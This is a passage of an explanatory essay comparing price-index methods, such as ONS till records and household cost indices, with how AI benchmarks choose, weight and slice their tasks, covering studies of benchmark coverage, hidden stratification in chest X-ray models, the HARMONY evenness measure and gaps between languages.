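
Over longer periods, cost increases differ more by housing tenure than by income. In the five years to March 2026, costs rose by 33.9% for low-income households and 33.6% for high-income ones, but by 37.6% for people with mortgages and 30.7% for private renters. In June 2025 private renters had the highest annual inflation rate of any group, at 4.5%, even though their costs rose least over the five years.

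### Three hundred million prices

ONS began using till records for about half of the grocery market with the February 2026 index, published in March. ONS says that roughly 300 million price points a month, from sales of over a billion units, have replaced 25,000 prices that collectors gathered in shops. Collectors still gather prices for the rest of the market.

The new data cover every product the participating retailers sell, in all their stores, and include the quantity sold. Prices are averages over three weeks of the month rather than readings from a single day. They include discounts for loyalty-card holders and for buying several items, which the old method leaves out.

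Categories are broader too. ONS used to price particular items, such as a packet of basmati rice of a certain size. For the shops with till records, it now puts basmati, microwaveable rice, rice cakes and all other forms of rice except flour in one category.

Knowing the quantities lets ONS weight each product by its sales. The basic formula is the Törnqvist index:

ln P = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(p₁ / p₀)

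Here p₀ and p₁ are a product's prices in the two months, and s₀ and s₁ are its shares of spending in those months. Suppose value pasta rises in price by 50% and all other pasta by 5%. If value pasta's share of spending is 8% in the first month and 12% in the second, its weight is 10%, and the index rises by 8.8%.

Under the old method, the measured price rise depended on which packets the collectors chose. With the Jevons formula, one value packet and one ordinary packet would have given a rise of 25.5%, while two ordinary packets would have given 5%. Till records remove this chance in the shops they cover, so the value packet always counts, in proportion to what people spend on it.

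Products come on and off sale, so ONS combines many comparisons between months. It takes a 25-month window and compares the first month with the last by way of each month in the window. For example, to compare January 2024 with January 2026 by way of February 2024, it multiplies the price change from January to February 2024 by the change from February 2024 to January 2026. A product that went on sale in February 2024 can then count towards the second change. ONS averages the results for all 25 months, a procedure known as GEKS.

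Each comparison uses only products sold in both months. If a supermarket drops its 45p rice and its customers have to buy a £1.05 bag, the index should hardly move as long as neither product's price has changed. The till records would show that sales of the cheap bag had stopped, but the official method does not count the extra 60p as inflation. Monroe's complaint about disappearing value ranges therefore applies to the new index as much as to the old one.

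### A small effect on the CPI

ONS tested the change to till records by recalculating inflation from January 2019 to June 2025. On average, the change lowered the annual CPI rate by 0.03 percentage points. The published rate, which has one decimal place, would have differed in 39 of 66 months.

| Year | Average effect on annual CPI inflation |
|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.03 points |
| 2021 | +0.04 points |
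| 2022 | −0.07 points |
| 2023 | −0.09 points |
| 2024 | −0.06 points |
| 2025 (to June) | +0.01 points |

The effect looks small partly because groceries make up only 12% to 15% of the basket, and the CPI still measures half of them with the old method. An effect of 0.09 points on the CPI corresponds to about 0.7 points on grocery inflation.

Better data lowered measured inflation in 2022 and 2023, even though prices of the cheapest products were rising fastest. This could happen because the CPI averages cheap and expensive products together, and the new data also include more discounts. ONS suggests that loyalty discounts became more common in those years, or that people switched to products with lower inflation. Loyalty discounts seem more likely to be the main cause, because discounting was the biggest factor in the product categories ONS examined closely, and the IFS economists found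 that households were moving towards the cheapest products, which had the highest inflation.

Discounts can make a large difference to a single basket. In an example from The Grocer, prices were 2.9% higher than a year earlier without loyalty offers, 2.5% higher with them, and 0.9% higher once multi-buy deals were also included. A shopper without a loyalty card, or without the money to buy three packets at once, may not get the lower prices that are now part of the average.

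### What tills leave out

ONS receives no information about individual shoppers, as Hardie noted when announcing the change. A till record may show that a store sold 400 packets of value pasta, but not whether poor households bought them. The HCIs have used till records since May 2026, but only through the same class-level price indices that ONS applies to every household group.

ONS could still use the records to measure cheapflation. It could rank the products in each category by price per gram, divide them into tiers and publish an index for each tier, as the IFS economists did with household purchases. These indices would show whether prices of the cheapest products were rising faster, but not who was affected. They would also be far more reliable than the 2022 study of website prices.

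Outside researchers may find it harder to check for cheapflation than before. ONS used to publish the individual price quotes behind the CPI, in which the IFS economists found signs of cheapflation. It has stopped publishing them for food, drink and tobacco and now offers only aggregate figures. The UK Statistics Authority's *Advisory Panel on Consumer Prices Stakeholder minutes* (2026) record that ONS is unlikely to be able to share the till data through its secure research service. Checks on cheapflation will therefore depend more on commercial household panels or on ONS doing the work itself.

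### Which index for interest rates, and which for benefits

An index weighted by money spent suits the Bank of England's interest rate decisions because, as ONS explains, it tracks the purchasing power of the pound. The HCIs include mortgage payments, which rise when the Bank raises interest rates. If the Bank targeted the HCIs, raising rates to bring inflation down would therefore increase measured inflation, at least at first.

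Benefits are different because they are meant to protect the people who receive them. The government generally raises them in line with September's CPI inflation. In September 2023 this was 6.7%, as BreakingNews.ie's *Inflation holds firm as easing food costs offset by fuel rises* (2023) reported, while the HCI rate for low-income households was 8.2%. On benefits of £100 a week, the difference is £1.50 a week.

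Differences like this can build up. The Royal Statistical Society calculated that costs for low-income households rose by 29.2% between June 2021 and June 2025, while the CPI rose by 24.8%. An income that rose in line with the CPI over those four years would have lost about 3.4% of its purchasing power as measured by the HCI (124.8 divided by 129.2 is 0.966).

The Royal Statistical Society's *Measuring household inflation* accepts that the CPI is vital for monetary policy, but asks the government to review how it raises benefits and to start using the HCIs in those decisions. In *A Consumer Price Index Designed Specifically to Measure Inflation*, Astin and Leyland (2022) want ONS to publish an HCI every month alongside the CPI or the version of it that includes housing costs.

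The principle is sound, but the present HCIs are poorly suited to setting benefits automatically. ONS published the September 2023 CPI in mid-October but the matching HCIs only in December. The HCIs are still "official statistics in development", and ONS may revise them after the government has used them to set payments. Low-income households are also not the same group as benefit claimants. More money and staff could fix most of these problems, and in the meantime ministers could use the HCIs as a check on the CPI figure.

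Switching to the Household Costs Indices (HCIs) would not necessarily help someone who relies on value brands, because the HCIs are calculated as if the price of value bread rises as fast as the price of premium bread. The Royal Statistical Society recognises this and has asked the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to build differences between brands into the indices. The society's *Measuring Inflation as households see it* (2023) describes this as a major long-term project.

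### Linking tills to households

To do this, ONS needs to know which products each group of households buys. It wouldn't have to measure every price separately for each group. Suppose till records show that prices have risen by 36% for value bread, 26% for standard bread and 16% for premium bread, and a household panel gives each group's spending:

| Group | Value | Standard | Premium | Bread inflation |
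|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer households | 50% | 35% | 15% | 29.5% |
| Richer households | 15% | 35% | 50% | 22.5% |

The HCIs would give both groups the same rise, about 26% if the groups spend equal amounts on bread. If till data is linked to the panel, the tills supply accurate prices and the panel is needed only for the spending shares. Measuring those shares takes far fewer households than tracking the price of every loaf.

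Randolph and colleagues reviewed several ways to make the connection. A commercial panel, like the one the IFS economists used, is the most direct. But panels are expensive, and in the studies reviewed they typically covered only 15% to 40% of the goods in the CPI. They tend to miss fresh food without barcodes, and they don't cover rent or school fees.

Loyalty cards could link purchases to the details customers gave when they joined, as they did in a study in Japan. Where retailers hold only a postcode, statisticians could use the average income of the area, although rich and poor people often live near each other. ONS could also give the households in its spending survey an app for scanning receipts. That would connect purchases to good data on income, but it would cost a lot to run and might put off some of the people whose shopping matters most here.

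The cheapest option is a one-off study of how the gap between groups varies with overall inflation, which ONS could then use to adjust the HCIs each quarter. The IFS results suggest a problem with this, because the gap in grocery inflation opened up suddenly after years without one. A model fitted to those years would not have predicted the gap, and the surge provides only one episode for fitting a new model.

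None of these methods would be quick or cheap. New Zealand and Australia publish similar indices for household groups, but they haven't solved the problem either. The obvious place to start is groceries, which the panels cover well and for which ONS already has till records.

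## Audits of what AI evaluation suites contain

The ONS can check its basket against a survey of household spending. Nobody keeps an official record of the tasks people need AI to do, so researchers have compared AI tests with data on jobs, what workers want AI to do, and chatbot use. They found common kinds of work that few tests include. But some of the neglected work is easy, and models may do better on it than their scores suggest.

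### Tests compared with jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. Agents are systems that work through a task step by step in a setting such as a web browser. The study included only benchmarks in which at least some tasks resemble real work.

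For the labour market, Wang and colleagues used O\*NET, a US government database that sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, such as management, and lists 41 activities that many jobs share, such as getting information. They gave a language model each task's instructions and the lists of job families and activities, and asked it to pick every entry that applied, so a single task could count towards several job families.

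To save money, they mapped only a sample of the larger benchmarks. They drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little variety, which left 10,288 tasks. WebShop, a simulated online shop, contributed 300 of its 12,251 tasks, while OfficeBench contributed all 300 of its tasks. The results therefore describe the typical benchmark better than the typical task, somewhat as a price index that weights households equally describes the typical household better than the typical pound spent.

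The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the mapping. According to the main text, two people checked 90 examples, and their agreement with the language model was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. According to the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with 92% and 93% of the model's choices. Many disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

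Computing and mathematics, mostly programming, dominate the tests but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Three other job families get very little attention, although most of their work happens on computers:

| Job family | Share of test examples | Share of the work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

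The smallest shares are the least certain. Only about 58 examples fall under legal work, and if one in a hundred of the other examples also belonged there, its share would rise from 0.3% to 1.3%. Law also employs few people, so its share would be small even if the examples matched the workforce. The gap for management is more convincing, because about 7% of American workers are managers.

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%), where a single example counts as coverage. Reweighting could make the few legal tasks count for more, but it can't make up for the ten job families that have no tasks.

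Test designers concentrate on two work activities, getting information and working with computers. When Wang and colleagues weight workers by how much each activity matters in their jobs, these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Few tests involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of this. A program either passes its checks or it doesn't, while a manager's decision may take months to judge. They accept that programming deserves some extra attention because software can do work in many other fields. They also point out that older tests, which require a single answer, already cover simple parts of many neglected jobs. The 0.3% for law therefore applies only to agent tests.

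A shortage of management tasks doesn't show that models are bad at management. To find out, researchers need scores on the neglected tasks themselves.

### GDPval and weighting by money

Wang and colleagues compared the tests with both total pay and the number of workers. The choice of weight matters for the same reason as in a price index. Suppose an economy has 1 million managers on $120,000 and 3 million care workers on $30,000. Managers make up 25% of the workers but receive 57% of the pay, so more than half the marks in a test weighted by pay would be for management.

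OpenAI used pay to choose the occupations for *GDPval*, a test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The company started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay, counting only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

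Total pay depends on the number of workers as well as their salaries, so low-paid jobs can qualify. Two million clerks earning $40,000 each make $80 billion in total, while 400,000 specialists earning $150,000 each make $60 billion.

GDPval uses money to select occupations but not to weight them, much as ONS does with the products its collectors price. An occupation that narrowly misses selection has no weight, and each selected occupation counts for about 2.3% of the score, with 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public set of 220. If one occupation earned $300 billion of the $3 trillion, weighting by pay would give it 10%.

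GDPval covers more kinds of work than any other benchmark in the audit. Its 220 public tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families, while the 2,294 programming tasks in SWE-bench cover three.

Coverage is thinner within each occupation. The public tasks involve 208 (14%) of the 1,470 duties that Patwardhan and colleagues took from O\*NET. The researchers left out work that requires specialised company software, personal data or conversations with other people. Reviewers also checked that each task was representative of the occupation, and experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness. This check is sensible for a test of ordinary work, but a problem that an accountant meets once in ten years would probably not have passed it.

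The main score also doesn't measure how serious a model's failures are. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins, so a loss over untidy formatting counts the same as a loss over dangerous advice. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

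### What workers want to hand over

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) objected to choosing tasks by economic value, which they think treats AI as a replacement for workers. They used WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties in their own jobs from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over.

Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3, but still ranked them by total pay and chose 35. From these they took duties that also scored above 3, that an AI could do on a computer, and whose results others could mark. They turned the duties into 130 tasks.

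A GDPval task for reporters involves editing a story from a packet of sources. The reporters in the survey most wanted help checking facts, so the JobBench task requires the model to compare several years of water-quality records with official guidance and work out which communities are at risk.

Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench, the best result among the 36 setups that Li and colleagues tested. Scores on GDPval had passed 70. The two tests mark answers very differently, so this gap is weak evidence that models are worst at the work people most want to hand over. JobBench groups its checks and gives credit for a group only if the model passes every check in it. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent checks has only a 59% chance of earning credit for the group.

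JobBench also leaves out some of the tasks on which models do worst. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if, between them, the agents earned more than 90% of the possible credits. This filter helps remove tasks with faulty marking, but it also removes any task that every agent fails, even if workers badly want help with it.

### Cowen's consumption basket

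In July 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a closer equivalent of the CPI in *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, published on Marginal Revolution. He wanted to weight AI tests by what people use the models for, measured by time spent or, better, by how much they would pay for each use.

| Basket | What gets in | How much each part counts |
|---|---|---|
| CPI | Items that represent household purchases | Share of household spending |
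| GDPval | Digital occupations with high total pay | Every occupation equally |
| JobBench | Duties workers want to hand over, in occupations with high total pay | Every task equally |
| Cowen's proposal | Whatever people use AI for | Time spent or willingness to pay |

Cowen complains that test designers look for hard problems, such as those from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while most people want help with homework, recipes, travel plans or standard legal questions. He expected a basket of everyday uses to show much faster progress than the usual tests up to 2025, and slower progress afterwards, because answers to easy questions would soon have little room to improve.

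An invented model shows how both could happen:

| Success rate | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 60% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard problems | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Test with 90% hard problems | 10.5% | 36.5% | 72.8% |
| Everyday use with 90% easy requests | 54.5% | 88.5% | 95.2% |

Between the first two versions, everyday use improves by 34 points and the test score by 26. Between the second and third, everyday use improves by only 7 points and the test score by 36.

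Easy requests, like value pasta, are common but count for little in the average. The price of value pasta rose faster than average, but if Cowen is right, models do better on easy requests than on the test as a whole, so the score understates how well they perform for most users.

Cowen may be underrating the later gains, though. In the table, the last 7 points cut failed requests by more than half, from 11.5% to 4.8%, which is a large improvement for someone who depends on the answers.

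Cowen's two ways of weighting would also favour different people. Weighting by time counts an hour of a student's use the same as an hour of a banker's. Weighting by willingness to pay would give richer users more influence, as plutocratic weighting does in the CPI, because willingness to pay depends on income as well as need.

### What people ask chatbots

Studies of ChatGPT largely support Cowen's description. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming a small share. In October, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reported newer OpenAI figures, in which practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and coding help 4.6%.

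Claude, Anthropic's model, has a different mix of users. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that computing and mathematical work made up roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. (This employment figure is lower than Wang and colleagues' 7.6% and would make the mismatch between tests and jobs larger.) Because programming is a major use of Claude but a minor use of ChatGPT, the Artificial Analysis index, which gives coding a quarter of its weight, reflects Claude use much more closely.

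These studies sort requests mainly by subject, which is a poor guide to difficulty. "Practical advice" could mean how to boil an egg or how to leave a violent partner. Use is also shifting towards longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to AI agents. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Cowen's description of AI use as mostly easy fits chatbots better than tools like Codex.

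Weights based on use would need frequent updates. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests to 21% in a little over two years. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work use in one year. As Cowen noted, measured progress depends on whether the weights come from the start or the end of the period, a problem familiar from price indices.

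Requests also vary with the time of year. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. A test weighted by May usage would greatly understate the importance of tax help when people most need it.

There is now enough data to try Cowen's idea. OpenAI released *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) alongside figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Someone would still have to write good test tasks for each activity.

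### Would weighting by use help with rare tasks?

Weighting by use would help with common work that is underrepresented in tests. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' audit but 4% of Claude sessions, so its weight would almost triple.

Weighting by use would usually reduce the weight of rare tasks. If a type of request occurs once in 10,000, a single item in a test of 1,000 gives it a weight of 0.1%, but weighting by use would cut that to 0.01%. Including willingness to pay could offset this where people value the help highly. If users would pay 100 times the average for this type of request, its weight would be about 1%, much as a high price gives a rarely bought sofa weight in the CPI. That wouldn't help people with an urgent need and little money.

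Tasks that are individually uncommon can together make up most of what people do. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common work tasks made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier, partly because coding had moved to other Anthropic products. A test limited to those ten tasks would leave out about four-fifths of the conversations.

People stop asking for things a model does badly, which can raise its average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of requests of one type and 95% of the rest. If that type makes up 5% of requests, the average is 92.3%. If disappointed users give up until it makes up only 1%, the average rises to 94.5%, although the model hasn't improved. People who never start using AI, perhaps because it works poorly in their language, aren't counted at all.

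Low use of AI for a task does not prove low need, and management may be an example. In a survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks, though managers may have other reasons for not handing over their decisions. The surveys behind JobBench have an advantage over usage data because workers can ask for help that no model can yet give.

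### How developers respond to the weights

Weights also affect which abilities developers try to improve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which a test designer announces how much each type of task will count, and a developer then decides how much effort to put into each. The developer dislikes both effort and risk, and the results of its effort are uncertain.

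For a single type of task, let v be its weight in the score and w the value to society of each point of improvement. Let x stand for how easily effort improves performance, s for the noise in the results (their variance) and r for how much the developer dislikes risk. The developer's best response improves performance by xv, at a cost of ½xv². The risk adds a further cost of ½rsv². The designer wants to maximise the benefit to society minus both costs:

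wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

This is highest when its slope with respect to v is zero, so wx − xv − rsv = 0, which gives the best weight:

v\* = xw / (x + rs)

With no noise, the best weight is simply the task's value to society. More noise lowers it, and does so most for tasks that are hard to improve. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, with r set to 1 and each type of task treated separately:

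| Type of task | Value (w) | Ease of improvement (x) | Noise (s) | Best weight (v\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Rare task, few test items | 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rare task, more test items | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rare task is as valuable as the common one but gets a quarter of the weight, partly because a score based on few items is noisy. Adding items raises the best weight from 2 to 5. For a valuable but rarely tested task, writing more test items may therefore help more than giving extra weight to the few that exist. Some noise would remain, because training results also vary by chance.

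The formula maximises the total benefit, so it doesn't guarantee much to a small group whose needs are hard to meet. A designer who wanted to protect that group would have to give its tasks a higher value, w, and choosing that value is a judgement about whose needs matter.

Most benchmarks count every item equally. Haupt and colleagues examined what equal weighting rewards in OLMES, a collection of widely used tests of knowledge and reasoning. For half of the items, the cheapest way to improve a model was to train it on example answers. For 14%, it was to extend the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and improving on those items typically cost 29 times as much. Equal weighting gives developers good reason to work on the cheaper items first.

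Haupt and colleagues also compared OLMES with what workers in the WORKBank survey wanted from AI. A language model picked the five work activities that each OLMES item drew on most, and the researchers gave more weight to the closest matches. Only 6% of that weight fell on activities that workers were keen for AI both to automate and to assist with. Between 27% and 29% fell on activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement.

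Such a poor match is less surprising for OLMES than for a test of office work, because OLMES consists mostly of exam-style questions. The abilities they measure may be useful in jobs that the questions don't resemble. Haupt and colleagues found that every mathematics item they compared matched workers' wishes less well than at least one general-knowledge item, but they counted only workers' wishes, not the benefits to science, students or customers. JobBench relies on the same survey as Haupt and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence of what workers want.

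The estimates of cost and noise come from models far smaller than the leading ones, because nobody has published the necessary training records for large models. Haupt and colleagues can't tell whether noise would matter more or less in large models. They also haven't calculated a full set of best weights for OLMES, which would require them to choose a value for developers' risk aversion.

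## Benchmark scores split by subject, subgroup and language

Audits of test content show which tasks are scarce, but not how well models do them. If a test includes a task, researchers can often find out by splitting the existing results into slices (subgroups of test items or users) and scoring each one separately. Some of these splits have revealed serious weaknesses behind good averages. But small slices give unreliable scores, and researchers can't score a slice they haven't thought of or found.

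### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is an early and influential example. It examined a model trained to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

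A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test cases and scored the two groups separately:

| Collapsed lungs | Share of cases | AUC | Correct when the model reports a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

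The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. (A weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 would be about 0.91, not 0.87, so the comparison patients probably differed between the rows.)

An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it. One label covered both groups, much as one price index for bread covers both value and premium loaves.

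Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: a labelled category contains important subgroups that nobody has labelled. They also found it in other X-rays, where one model caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

Models don't always do worse on rare subgroups. On one set of limb X-rays, a model had an overall AUC of 0.91 for telling abnormal images from normal ones. Its AUC was higher for images showing metal hardware (0.98), which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, and much lower for degenerative joint disease (0.76), which made up 43%. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and many of the original labels were wrong.

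### Newer X-ray models

The same weakness has appeared in much newer models. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight large image models, six of them medical, in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. In their data, 74% of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, compared with 11% of the other patients. A program that checked only for a tube would have classified 81% of the images correctly.

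The smallest quarter of collapsed lungs are hard to see. Among these, MedImageInsights, one of the better models, found 96.7% of those with a tube but only 50.0% of those without. Retraining the whole model, instead of just adding a simple classifier to it, raised the 50.0% to 72.0%.

The researchers also had the models outline the collapsed area, and MedImageInsights did about equally badly with and without a tube, with overlap scores of 0.21 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that the untreated cases were no harder to see, and that the tube helped the model name the condition but not locate the collapsed lung.

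The gap isn't always large. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP on the same collection of X-rays as the 2019 study and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also list earlier work that found the familiar pattern in a second collection and in six models trained on images and text, including MedCLIP. Some of their drain labels came from another AI model and were unreliable. Three of five images they inspected showed a drain despite a "no drain" label. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured anew for each model, with labels that someone has checked.

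### HARMONY, a measure of evenness

Reading dozens of separate scores for every benchmark is tedious. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a single figure, HARMONY, for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark.

The first step is to group the questions. For each question, they take the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, averaged over the words of the correct answer. Two questions count as similar if these probabilities are similar:

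similarity = exp(−τ × d)

Here d measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ (the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions), and τ sets the scale. A clustering program then sorts the questions into 2 to 20 groups, using whichever number makes the groups tightest and best separated. In a check with specially written questions, the method matched 77.7% of paraphrases but only 2.1% of lookalike questions with different answers.

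The second step compares each group's score with the average. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and the model gets a share aᵢ of them right, its average score is μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ. HARMONY, H, follows from three formulas:

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

K is 1 for a group that scores exactly the average, and it falls towards 0 as the group's score moves away from the average. The second formula combines K with the group's size to give each group a share, and the shares add up to 1. The third formula gives H, the entropy of those shares divided by its maximum for k groups. H is 1 if every group has the same share and close to 0 if one group's share is nearly 1. How fast K falls depends on b, which is 1.48 times the median distance of the group scores from their own median, or 2 percentage points if that is larger.

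Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely. It tended to vary less between models on benchmarks where its average was high.

They then removed questions that closely resembled others, to make the benchmarks more balanced. They removed more questions from less even benchmarks, from about 7% at a HARMONY of 0.9 to about 29% at 0.4. Models' average scores shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, often by more than chance would explain. Scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

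The same pattern appeared with equal shares of questions removed from every benchmark, from 10% to 50%, so the number of questions removed doesn't seem to explain the larger shifts. The PubMedQA average therefore depends heavily on which questions its makers happened to include, but this doesn't show that the new average is closer to what a doctor or researcher needs.

### Even and bad

HARMONY measures evenness, not quality, as an invented benchmark with three equal groups of questions shows:

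| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 60% | 81.7% | 0.34 |
| Strong, with half the gaps | 95% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 0.34 |

The weak model gets the highest possible HARMONY because all its groups score exactly the average. For the first strong model, b is 7.4 points, so K is 0.039, 0.283 and 0.0002 for the three groups. The groups' shares are 12%, 88% and less than 0.1%, which gives an H of 0.34, even though this model scores at least twice as high as the weak model in every group.

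The last row shows another limitation of HARMONY, which stays the same when the gaps between groups halve because b halves too. A reader still has to look at the worst group's score to see how far it falls behind.

HARMONY can also miss failures in a small group of questions. If three large groups and a fourth with only 2% of the questions each score 90%, HARMONY is 0.85, because the groups differ in size. If the model instead fails every question in the small group, HARMONY drops only to 0.79. The formula weights groups by size, so a small group has little effect on it, just as it has little effect on the average that HARMONY is meant to check.

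Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a real example of a weak model with high HARMONY. On college biology questions, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family got 47.2% right and had a HARMONY of 0.951, while a much larger one got 91.0% right and had 0.859. (Applying the formula to their published group scores gives about 0.65 and 0.72 instead, perhaps because they group the questions separately for each model.) They recommend reporting HARMONY alongside accuracy and acknowledge that a high value doesn't rule out narrow coverage.

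### Scores by language

Language is one of the easiest ways to split results, because testers know which language each question is in. But a developer may publish only an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports average scores of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages including French, Yoruba and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages.

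Neither figure shows which language did worst. Each of the 42 languages makes up about 2.4% of the average, so in an extreme case, 41 languages could score 95% and the last 53%, and the average would still be 94.0%.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o shows how large the gaps between languages used to be. It gives scores for English and five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili and 6.1% in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English, 42.7% in Amharic and 37.4% in Northern Sotho.

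Independent tests in 2026 found smaller gaps for the best models and very large gaps for some others. These tests often group languages by how much written material exists for training, with "low-resource" languages having little.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports how well models translate text through a sequence of languages and back to the original. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored 79.0 and 27.8. The low-resource scores are averages of two sequences. On the harder one, Gemini-3-Flash scored 72.6 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 18.8.

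In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages published in October, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. The gap was much larger for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Some of these were small models from 2024, older than Gemini-3.7-Flash, so their age may explain part of the difference.

The gap also depends on the task. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored almost the same when summarising text in English (37.4) and in low-resource languages (36.2). These scores measure overlap with a reference summary, not the percentage of correct answers. A multiple-choice test like Global MMLU doesn't require a model to write in the language, so a good result is only weak evidence that the model writes it well.

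The gap is closing. *M-GATE* (2026) compares translation scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models released at different times:

| | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages, average | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Low-resource languages, average | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Gap | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The gap narrowed partly because scores in high-resource languages had little room to rise, so the narrowing looks more impressive than it is. But scores in low-resource languages did improve. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in those languages, which is still below the average model's score in high-resource ones.

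So the evidence no longer supports a general claim that leading models fail outside English. But for someone who works in a poorly covered language, the choice of model matters far more than one would expect from English scores, and even the best 2026 models in these tests did somewhat worse in such languages than in English.

### Can an average predict an untested task?

There is still a reasonable case for trusting average scores. Epoch AI compared how at least 15 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If models that do well on maths also tend to do well on coding, they may do well on tasks that nobody has tested.

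This is good evidence that models share some general ability. A user who can't test a rare task is probably better off with a model that has a high average than with one that has a low average. But the correlation concerns the order of the models, not how well any of them perform:

| Model | Average score | Score on a rare slice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% |
| B | 70% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 15% |
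| D | 90% | 20% |

The rank correlation in this invented case is 1, but the best model still fails on four in five rare tasks. The translation results show a similar pattern with real models. Gemini-3-Flash beat GPT-OSS-120B in both groups of languages, but by 14 points in high-resource languages and about 52 points in low-resource ones.

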